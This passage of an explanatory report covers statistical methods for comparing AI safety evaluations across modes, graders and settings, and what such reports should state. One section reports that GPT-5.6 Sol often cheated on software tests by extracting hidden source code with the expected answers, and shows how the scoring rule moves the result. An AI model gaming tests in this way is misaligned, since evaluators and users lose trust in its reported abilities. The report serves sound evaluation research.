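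Repeating runs cannot correct a grader's consistent errors. In a safety test with 141 items and three grading models, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance in the overall result to differences between the graders' average verdicts. Adding graders would have improved precision more than adding items or repeating runs. If modes differ in style, a tester should check the graders against human labels separately in each mode.

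### Why the modes should share items

If two modes are tested on different items, one may get easier items than the other. Giving both modes the same items removes this source of error. The tester calculates the difference between the modes on each item, then averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √J, where J is the number of items. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes this paired calculation as one of its two standard ways to compare models.

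Suppose a second mode complies 75% of the time with the 40 borderline requests in the refusal example, instead of 50%, and still refuses the other 160. Its compliance rate is 15%, 5 points higher than in the first mode. The standard error of that difference depends on whether the modes share items:

| Runs per item in each mode | 200 different items for each mode | The same 200 items for both |
|---|---|---|
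| 1 | 3.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 1.0 point |

With five runs, the 5-point difference is 4.3 standard errors when the modes are tested on the same items. It is only 1.8 standard errors when the items differ, which is not significant at the usual level. Both designs use the same number of answers.

Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison of modes than in estimating the rate of a single mode. Pairing removes most of the variation between items, so most of the remaining noise is variation between runs, which repeats reduce. In the example, the standard error of the paired comparison would be 1.0 with 1,000 shared items run once each, and 1.2 with 200 items run five times each. For the rate of a single mode, the corresponding standard errors were 0.9 and 1.6.

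Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, once the comparison was paired, the noise from generating different answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger gains when the two systems are similar, which should favour comparisons between modes of one model. However, the data come from tests of correctness, so the size of the gain for refusals is uncertain.

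Testers can also run the default mode twice and compare the results as if they came from two modes. Any measured difference must then come from noise or a fault in the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. In the refusal example with five runs per item, two samples of the same mode would differ by more than 2 points about one time in 20. A larger gap is a reason to look for a fault, such as an update to the model during the test.

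A tester can't conclude that two modes behave alike just because the difference between them is not significant, since a small test can easily miss a difference. *A Calibrated Instrument* sets equivalence bounds, the largest differences that would still be unimportant, in advance. If the bound is 3 points and the 95% interval extends 2 points either side of the measured difference, the modes count as equivalent only when that difference is 1 point or less.

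### Failures that rarely appear

If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has a 10% chance of finding it, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs.

When no failures appear, the same formula gives an upper 95% bound, which is the failure rate p at which n runs would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. If OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never attacked a decoy target came from 60 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. With 3,000 runs, the bound would be 0.1%.

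Repeated runs of one request are not independent evidence about new requests. If a mode produces no failures on 200 requests with five runs each, the upper bound of 3/1,000 = 0.3% applies to the average failure rate on those 200 requests. For new requests of the same kind, the safe upper bound is 3/200 = 1.5%, because all five runs of a request might always produce the same label.

New items are also better than repeated runs for finding rare failures. If a model fails half the time on one request in 100 and never on the rest, a test of 500 different requests, each run once, has a 92% chance of producing a failure. A test of 100 requests, each run five times, produces the same number of answers but has only a 62% chance, because it will often include no request on which the model can fail.

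Combining results across modes can hide a dangerous mode. If 1,000 different requests are divided equally between five modes and none produces a failure, the average failure rate across the modes is probably below 0.3%. But each mode had only 200 runs, so the upper bound for any one mode is 1.5%. To have 95% confidence in all five bounds at once, the tester has to raise each to about 2.3%.

### The worst of several noisy modes

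The mode with the highest measured rate is partly the worst mode and partly the unluckiest. If several modes have the same true rate and independent errors of the same size, the highest measured rate will exceed the true rate on average by

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_M)] × standard error

where M is the number of modes and each Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The first factor is about 0.85 for three modes, 1.27 for six and 1.87 for twenty.

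If six identical modes all had the 10% compliance rate from the refusal example, and each ran the same 200 items once, the highest measured rate would average 12.0%. The spread between the highest and lowest rates would average 4 points, although the true spread is zero. With five runs per item, these figures would fall to 10.9% and 1.8 points. Giving each mode different items would increase the bias, because the measured rates would then also vary with the choice of items.

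Messing uses this formula for the opposite problem, in which a developer tests many versions and publishes the best score. Before one launch, Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Messing estimates that if a single grading model with one prompt replaced the human voters, picking the best of 27 equally good versions could add 56 points to a rating. Averaging over three graders and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.

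The items held back for confirmation remove this bias. The tester uses the main comparison to identify the worst mode, then measures that mode's rate again on the held-back items and reports the second figure. This figure is less precise because it comes from fewer items. It can also slightly underestimate the true worst-mode rate, since the main comparison may have picked the wrong mode. In the supplement study, Balanced endorsed only five more supplements than Precise, so another round of answers could easily have reversed their order.

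Comparing more modes also increases the chance of finding a false difference. Six modes form 15 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold a tester would expect 0.75 false differences even if none of the modes really differed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.33% here. With the paired standard error of 1.2 points from the earlier example, a difference must then be at least about 3.4 points to be significant, up from 2.3.

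This correction is less severe when the tester plans fewer comparisons. If the tester decides in advance to compare each of the five other modes only with the default, the threshold is 1% and the difference needed is about 3.0 points. The tester can still examine the other pairs but should label any findings exploratory, as Larsen did with an analysis of which wordings led to unstable refusals.

### Too many settings to test every combination

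The main objection to testing across modes is the number of answers it requires. Five settings with two options each, such as thinking on or off and search on or off, make 32 configurations. Testing every combination (a full crossing) with 200 items and five runs would take 32,000 answers, and each further two-way setting would double that.

Much of the expense of a full crossing adds little precision. In the safety test with three grading models, Messing compared other designs with the simplest one, which used one grader and one prompt. Using three graders and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. Fully crossing three graders, five prompts and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the simplest design but reduced the error by only another 5%. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot with all the important factors, then spending on whichever factor causes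 the most variation.

That evidence supports testing sparingly when the aim is a precise average, but it does not show that a tester can safely ignore combinations of modes when looking for the worst one. Messing's prompts were different wordings of the same task, whereas a tutor role or a thinking switch may be meant to change what the model does. Messing advises treating reasoning modes as separate factors.

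To reduce the number of runs needed, a tester can pick a random configuration for each run, with probabilities that match actual use. The average result directly estimates the usage-weighted rate, however many settings there are. If the tester instead picks from all 32 configurations with equal probability, 1,000 answers to different items can also be used to estimate the average effect of each setting. For example, about 500 answers will have thinking on and 500 will have it off, so at a compliance rate near 10%, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points.

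Drawing configurations at random gives less detail about each one. If 1,000 answers are spread evenly across the 32 configurations, each gets about 31, and a measured rate of 10% would have a standard error of more than 5 points. If the draws follow actual use, a configuration with 1% of users gets only about 10 answers. Even if all 10 complied with the request, they would raise the overall rate by no more than 1 point, which the tester might not notice.

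A fractional design instead runs a chosen subset of the configurations on the same items. This retains the advantage of pairing, and a well-chosen subset includes each option equally often. However, it can confuse the effect of one setting with the joint effect of two others. In this invented example, the model complies with 30% of requests when it has a tutor role and thinking is off, and with 10% otherwise. Temperature has no effect. The tester runs four of the eight possible configurations:

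| Role | Thinking | Temperature | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 1 | 10% |
| None | On | 0 | 10% |
| Tutor | Off | 0 | 30% |
| Tutor | On | 1 | 10% |

Average compliance is 20% at temperature 0 and 10% at temperature 1, so the tester would wrongly conclude that a higher temperature halves compliance. Running the other four configurations would correct the mistake. Such joint effects occur in practice. For example, reasoning effort changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score far more in one harness than in the other.

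A tester who can collect 5,000 answers across the 32 configurations could use both designs. The first 1,000 answers would come from configurations drawn at random in proportion to their use, and would estimate the usage-weighted rate. Running eight configurations once on each of 200 shared items would take another 1,600 answers and help identify the settings with large effects. The remaining 2,400 would cover four runs of 200 unused items in the default and in the two most worrying configurations, which could include combinations not among the eight. This plan needs less than a sixth of the answers required for the full crossing, but could still miss a dangerous combination of settings that each look harmless on their own.

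## Comparing safety results obtained under different settings

In the five cases, changing a setting could affect a model's average result, the variation between runs or the style of its answers. This table gives a prominent result for each kind of setting.

| Setting | What moved | How far | Could a reader have guessed the direction from the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Creative, Balanced and Precise styles | Average: claims that a supplement works. No difference detected in accuracy | 29% to 48% of answers | No, Creative was the most cautious |
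| Temperature from 0 to 1, four small models | Mostly spread: requests whose label flipped within five runs | From 5–12% of requests to 13–24%, depending on the model | Yes for flips, no for compliance, which was lowest at 1 |
| Personality described in the system prompt | Average: success of adversarial requests | A rise of 56 points in one model, no change on plain requests | No, the conscientious personality caused that rise |
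| Thinking off or on | Refusals: almost nothing in two large models, mixed changes in small ones. Accuracy: better in some tests | 1 or 2 refusals in 200 in the large models. In a laboratory task, losses fell by about four fifths | Yes for accuracy, no for refusals |
| Reasoning effort, default to higher | Average: collisions of a simulated robot | 40.7 to 62.0 per attempt | No |
| Harness around GPT-6 Astra | Average: score on puzzle games | 36 to 80 points at equal effort | No |
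| Standard access or relaxed cyber safeguards | Average: cyber tasks completed | At least 85 points | Yes |

Mode names that describe a mechanism were more useful for predicting the safety result than names that describe a quality. Anyone who knows that a higher temperature flattens the probabilities would expect more flips, and relaxed safeguards should let more requests through. "Precise" and "conscientious" describe what a designer hopes for, so they would not have helped.

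The test also has to leave room for a change, which requests that every model firmly refuses do not.

Some settings barely changed the results, even where there was room for change. Xie and colleagues found similar totals at different temperatures, and thinking hardly changed how often Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 refused. Most of these tests could have missed a moderate effect, but they are still a useful check on the table, because researchers may be more likely to publish results for settings that made a difference.

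### How two models change places

A change of mode matters most to a comparison when it affects the models differently. In this invented example, a tester gives the same 1,000 harmful requests to two chatbots, each in a fast mode and a thinking mode:

| Compliance rate | Fast | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4% (default) | 9% |
| Chatbot B | 7% | 5% (default) |

Model A is safer than model B in the fast mode, but B is safer in the thinking mode. In the fast mode, A's rate of unsafe responses is 3 points lower than B's. Thinking raises A's rate by 5 points and lowers B's by 2, which leaves A's rate 4 points higher. If thinking had raised both rates by 5 points, A would have remained safer.

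A report that gives results for only one mode of each chatbot can favour either company, even if every figure is accurate. Chatbot A beats chatbot B when A is in fast mode and loses when A is in thinking mode, whichever mode B is in. Either developer could therefore make its own chatbot win by choosing which mode of A to test.

Even for ordinary users, which product is safer depends on how often they choose the thinking mode. If a share w of requests goes to the thinking mode in both products, the rates are 4 + 5w per cent for A and 7 − 2w per cent for B. They are equal at w = 3/7, so A is safer overall if users choose thinking for less than about 43% of their requests.

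In the personality experiment by Park and colleagues, Llama 2 7B was safer than the larger Llama 2 13B in the default state, but less safe when both were given the role of a performance engineer. The larger model had its safest result in this role, out of 15 job roles tested, so chance probably exaggerates its lead there.

In the robot test, when Xu and colleagues paused the simulated city while the models generated their responses, Inkling had the fewest collisions. When the city kept moving, Anthropic's Fable had the fewest, and Grok went from relatively few collisions to the most of all eight models. Timing may not explain the whole change, because the real-time version's instructions also encouraged shorter moves in busy scenes. Even so, a buyer who relied on the paused test to find the safest robot controller could choose the wrong model for a real street.

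### Identical settings for every model

Researchers who want to know how models themselves differ usually hold everything else constant. If two models get the same system prompt, temperature, tools and number of attempts, those settings are less likely to explain a gap in their results. Outsiders can repeat the test, and no developer gains an advantage by tuning the settings for its own model. The same approach works for a company that wants to know whether a new version of its model is safer than the last one.

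The weakness of fixing settings is that the same setting can affect models differently, as with effort labels and minimal harnesses. Even two modes of one model may have different recommended settings. Qwen 3's developers recommend a temperature of 0.7 with thinking off and 0.6 with thinking on, along with different top-p values, so a tester who uses the same decoding settings for both modes must depart from the recommendation in at least one.

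NAAIMES does not always require identical prompts, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Differences between companies' servers are less visible. Two providers may offer the same open model with different context limits, or one may round the model's weights to save memory, so the results may differ even when every setting in the tester's code is the same.

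Testing at several shared settings reduces the problem. If one model is safer at every setting that either side considers fair, the two sides don't need to agree on which setting is best. If the safety ranking changes between settings, as it does for chatbots A and B, evaluators should report that change as their result.

### Each system at its default

Most people never change the settings, so a consumer organisation or a regulator may care more about how the product behaves by default. The company chose the default and can reasonably be held responsible for it. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used this argument in their 2023 dispute with Microsoft. In the invented example, A does better under this rule, at 4% against 5%.

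A year later, Google made almost the same argument against AlgorithmWatch. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) describes a test by AlgorithmWatch and CASM Technology before elections in the German states of Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. They put 512 prompts to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT several times a day from 29 July to 12 August 2024, and analysed 107,021 answers. They concluded that the chatbots were still unreliable sources of political information.

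The Gemini answers came through the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model. Google replied that people would normally use the Gemini app or website, and that the answers could not have been reproduced there. It also said that Gemini blocked election questions as intended in the company's own tests.

Both accounts could be true. A company can put an election filter in its app but not in its API. The same model would then refuse election questions in the app and give false answers through the API. In that case, AlgorithmWatch's result would describe what developers could build on Gemini, while Google's would describe what most voters saw. Marsh's article gives no figures for Google's tests, so readers cannot check how reliably the app blocked such questions.

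The 107,021 answers amount to about 209 for each prompt, which is enough to measure the variation between runs precisely, but none of those repeats would reveal a filter that exists only in the app. If the testers had also entered 50 of their prompts by hand in the app, they could have measured any difference between the app and the API directly. Automated tests usually go through an API because it is cheaper and more reliable, so the same objection could apply to many other studies.

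A product can have several defaults, so testers have to report which one they used. Defaults also change without notice, and a developer that expects testers to use the default could make it especially cautious while leaving a less cautious mode easy to select. Testing only the default mode is also unsuitable for studying deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with a crime has good reason to try the other modes.

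### Each system at its strongest

Tests of dangerous abilities are meant to show how much a determined user could get out of a system, so testers look for the prompt, effort level and harness that bring out the most ability in each model. The equivalent in a refusal test is to compare models in the mode where each complies most often. By this rule, B is the safer choice in the invented example, at 7% compliance against 9%. The rule suits a developer deciding whether to release a model and a government assessing what the model could enable, because testers are less likely to miss a danger through a poor choice of settings.

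A model's highest measured rate of unsafe behaviour depends on how many settings the tester tried. A tester might try 10 system prompts on one model and 50 on another, when the prompts make no real difference to either. If each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the 10 will be about 4.6 points too high on average, and the highest of the 50 about 6.7 points too high. If the models are equally safe, the second will look about 2 points more dangerous on average because the tester tried more prompts on it.

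Held-back requests remove this error, but a longer search may still give a model a real advantage by finding a prompt that works better. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record every change they tried, why they made it and how it affected the results, so that readers can at least compare the effort spent on each model.

Evaluators can also have unequal access to help from developers. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, a guide to setting up its Codex harness before METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). An academic group that compares Sol with a rival model may get such help for only one of them, or for neither.

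### The grader's mode

A grading model's settings can change a result as much as the settings of the model under test. Whether the grader should generate reasoning before giving a verdict depends on how many false alarms the tester can accept.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify text as safe or unsafe. Thinking improved its overall accuracy. With thinking on and the ordinary threshold, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. The researchers then raised the threshold until the model flagged no more than 1% of safe texts. It then caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with thinking on and 40.0% with thinking off.

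The classifier gives each text a probability of being unsafe, and a tester tightens the threshold by accepting only the most confident verdicts. This works if wrong verdicts are less confident than right ones. But after reasoning, the classifier gave most texts a probability close to 0% or 100%, even when it was wrong. In one example, the probability for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. A stricter threshold cannot separate such a mistake from a correct warning. Without reasoning, the mistakes had more moderate probabilities, so the threshold removed more of them.

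The effect on a published safety figure follows from a short formula. If a share p of a model's answers is unsafe, and the grader catches a share R of those and wrongly flags a share F of the rest, the measured rate is

Rp + F(1 − p) = F + (R − F)p

The last two columns of this table apply the formula to two invented models, one with 5% unsafe answers and one with 15%:

| Grader | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts flagged | Measured rate if 5% are unsafe | Measured rate if 15% are unsafe |
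|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on, ordinary threshold | 76.9% | 15.3% | 18.4% | 24.5% |
| Thinking on, strict threshold | 13.8% | 1% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Thinking off, strict threshold | 40.0% | 1% | 3.0% | 6.9% |

The same answers could thus produce a rate of 18.4%, 3.0% or 1.6%. The grader also shrinks the 10-point gap between the models to (R − F) times its true size, which is 6.2 points in the top row, 1.3 in the middle row and 3.9 in the bottom row. A thinking grader at a strict threshold would make the two models look almost equally safe. The models keep their order in every row because the calculation assumes that the grader makes the same errors on both. If one model's writing style causes more grading errors, the order can change.

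The averages may even be too favourable for refusal tests, which require the grader to judge models' answers, because they also include tests in which it judged users' prompts. In the five tests on answers, the thinking grader caught between 0% and 8.4% of unsafe texts at the strict threshold. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept most of the benefits of each, but this requires running the grader twice.

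Thinking helps more with some judgements than others. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, asked three small Qwen 3 models to pick the better of two answers. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems, and by almost as much on difficult chat comparisons. The paper reports that accuracy improved most on the chat comparisons, but its results show larger gains on the reasoning problems for all three models.

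Thinking added only 0.1 to 3.5 points on safety comparisons. Written grading instructions helped the two larger models far more. The instructions described a correct refusal, penalised answers that hedged while still giving harmful content, and covered refusals of harmless requests. With these instructions and no thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 95%, compared with 88% for thinking alone. This makes sense if recognising a proper refusal depends more on knowing the policy than on reasoning. Much larger graders, which the experiment did not include, may already apply such a policy without detailed instructions.

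Thinking made the 4-billion-parameter grader less sensitive to irrelevant features. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers in a safety comparison, its verdict stayed the same 93% of the time with thinking on and 89% with it off. Padding the worse answer with extra words also misled it less with thinking on, although they tested this only on chat and reasoning items. Resistance to padding matters when a tester compares a terse mode with a talkative one.

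### What counts as a failure

The rule for what counts as a refusal can affect a safety score as much as the choice of grader. In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilling a harmful request if it contains content that directly helps, even after an apology or a warning. An answer that opens with "Sure" but provides nothing useful counts as a refusal, so nonsense would too. The cruder of Park and colleagues' graders, which looked only for stock refusal phrases, would count nonsense as a success for the attacker. A high temperature that turned compliant answers into gibberish would therefore improve a model's safety score under Xie and colleagues' rule but leave it unchanged under the cruder one.

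Using the same grader would remove some of these differences. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels and found that small models fine-tuned on enough of these labels agreed with people more than 80% of the time, a rate similar to that of much larger models. A grader of that size takes little compute to run and is easy to publish, so different groups could share it.

Reports also combine repeated runs in different ways. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time and is run three times independently, the average compliance rate is 30%, the chance that it complies in most of the runs is 21.6%, and the chance that it complies at least once is 65.7%. All three are legitimate summaries, so two models reported at 21.6% and 30% may behave identically.

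METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a scoring rule can move a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

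| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

The highest estimate for Sol is about 24 times the lowest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares these figures with an earlier result of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The scoring rule alone reverses the order, with Sol behind if cheating counts as failure and far ahead if it counts as success. However, the interval for the lowest estimate extends to 40 hours, so it does not firmly place Sol behind. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so any comparison in this range is unstable.

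Leaving out the disputed runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, so it is not a neutral compromise. Counting cheating as failure suits an employer who wants to know how much honest work the model will finish. Counting it as success credits the model with tasks it did not really solve, although finding a loophole is also an ability that matters for safety. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It based its judgement that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

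METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could follow the same scoring rule and still get different horizons because one forbade shortcuts more clearly.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on testing language models now covers most of these settings, though much of it concerns tests of ability. NAAIMES asks evaluators to justify the temperature and other decoding settings, and to "report reasoning effort settings alongside results". It also asks them to name the provider, explain how they combined repeated runs, and "document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled".

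The US standards institute, NIST, released its own draft guidance on 30 January 2026 and invited comments for two months. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly address the technical staff who run tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for designing a test as comparability, external validity (whether results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. Comparability corresponds closely to using identical settings, external validity to using defaults, and performance optimisation to using each system's strongest settings. A tester who follows the draft still has to choose between these approaches according to the purpose of the test. According to the draft, "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case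 behavior", which would favour testing each system at its strongest.

The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, so testers can measure consistency as well as the average. The refusal tests at different temperatures support their argument.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets broader requirements. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without giving the settings to whoever repeats the test. External validity also requires some explanation of how the tested configuration differs from the one people use.

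In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) covers a wider range of tests. The department asks evaluators to report the model version, the temperature, the system and user prompts, and the version and prompt of any model used as a grader. It also asks them to state whether they are describing a typical user, an expert or an attacker, and whether that person gets one attempt or hundreds. These details would have helped readers interpret the Gemini dispute.

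ISED accepts that evaluators should keep some material private, including prompts that would help people to misuse a model. Sometimes the mode is part of the attack. If a role in the system prompt makes a model comply far more often, readers need the wording to understand the result, but attackers could copy it. The tester can give the full prompt to the developer and to government institutes, and publish only a general description. The temperature, the effort level and the grader's settings would help an attacker much less, so testers rarely have a good reason to omit them.

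### What a report has to state

Two reports do not need identical settings for a useful comparison, but readers have to be able to see where the settings differ. Before anyone sets one safety figure beside another, both reports should state:

- the exact model version, the app or interface and its provider, and the dates of the test
- the system prompt, decoding, thinking, effort, tools and harness, including which of these are defaults and how many tokens or seconds the thinking took
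- which safeguards were on and what level of access the tester had
- how many requests the test contained, where they came from and whether they were plain or adversarial
- how many times each request ran and how the tester combined the runs
- the grader's version, instructions and settings, its error rate against human labels in each mode, and its treatment of partial answers, nonsense and cheating
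- the result and its uncertainty for every mode tested, including any that the headline figure leaves out
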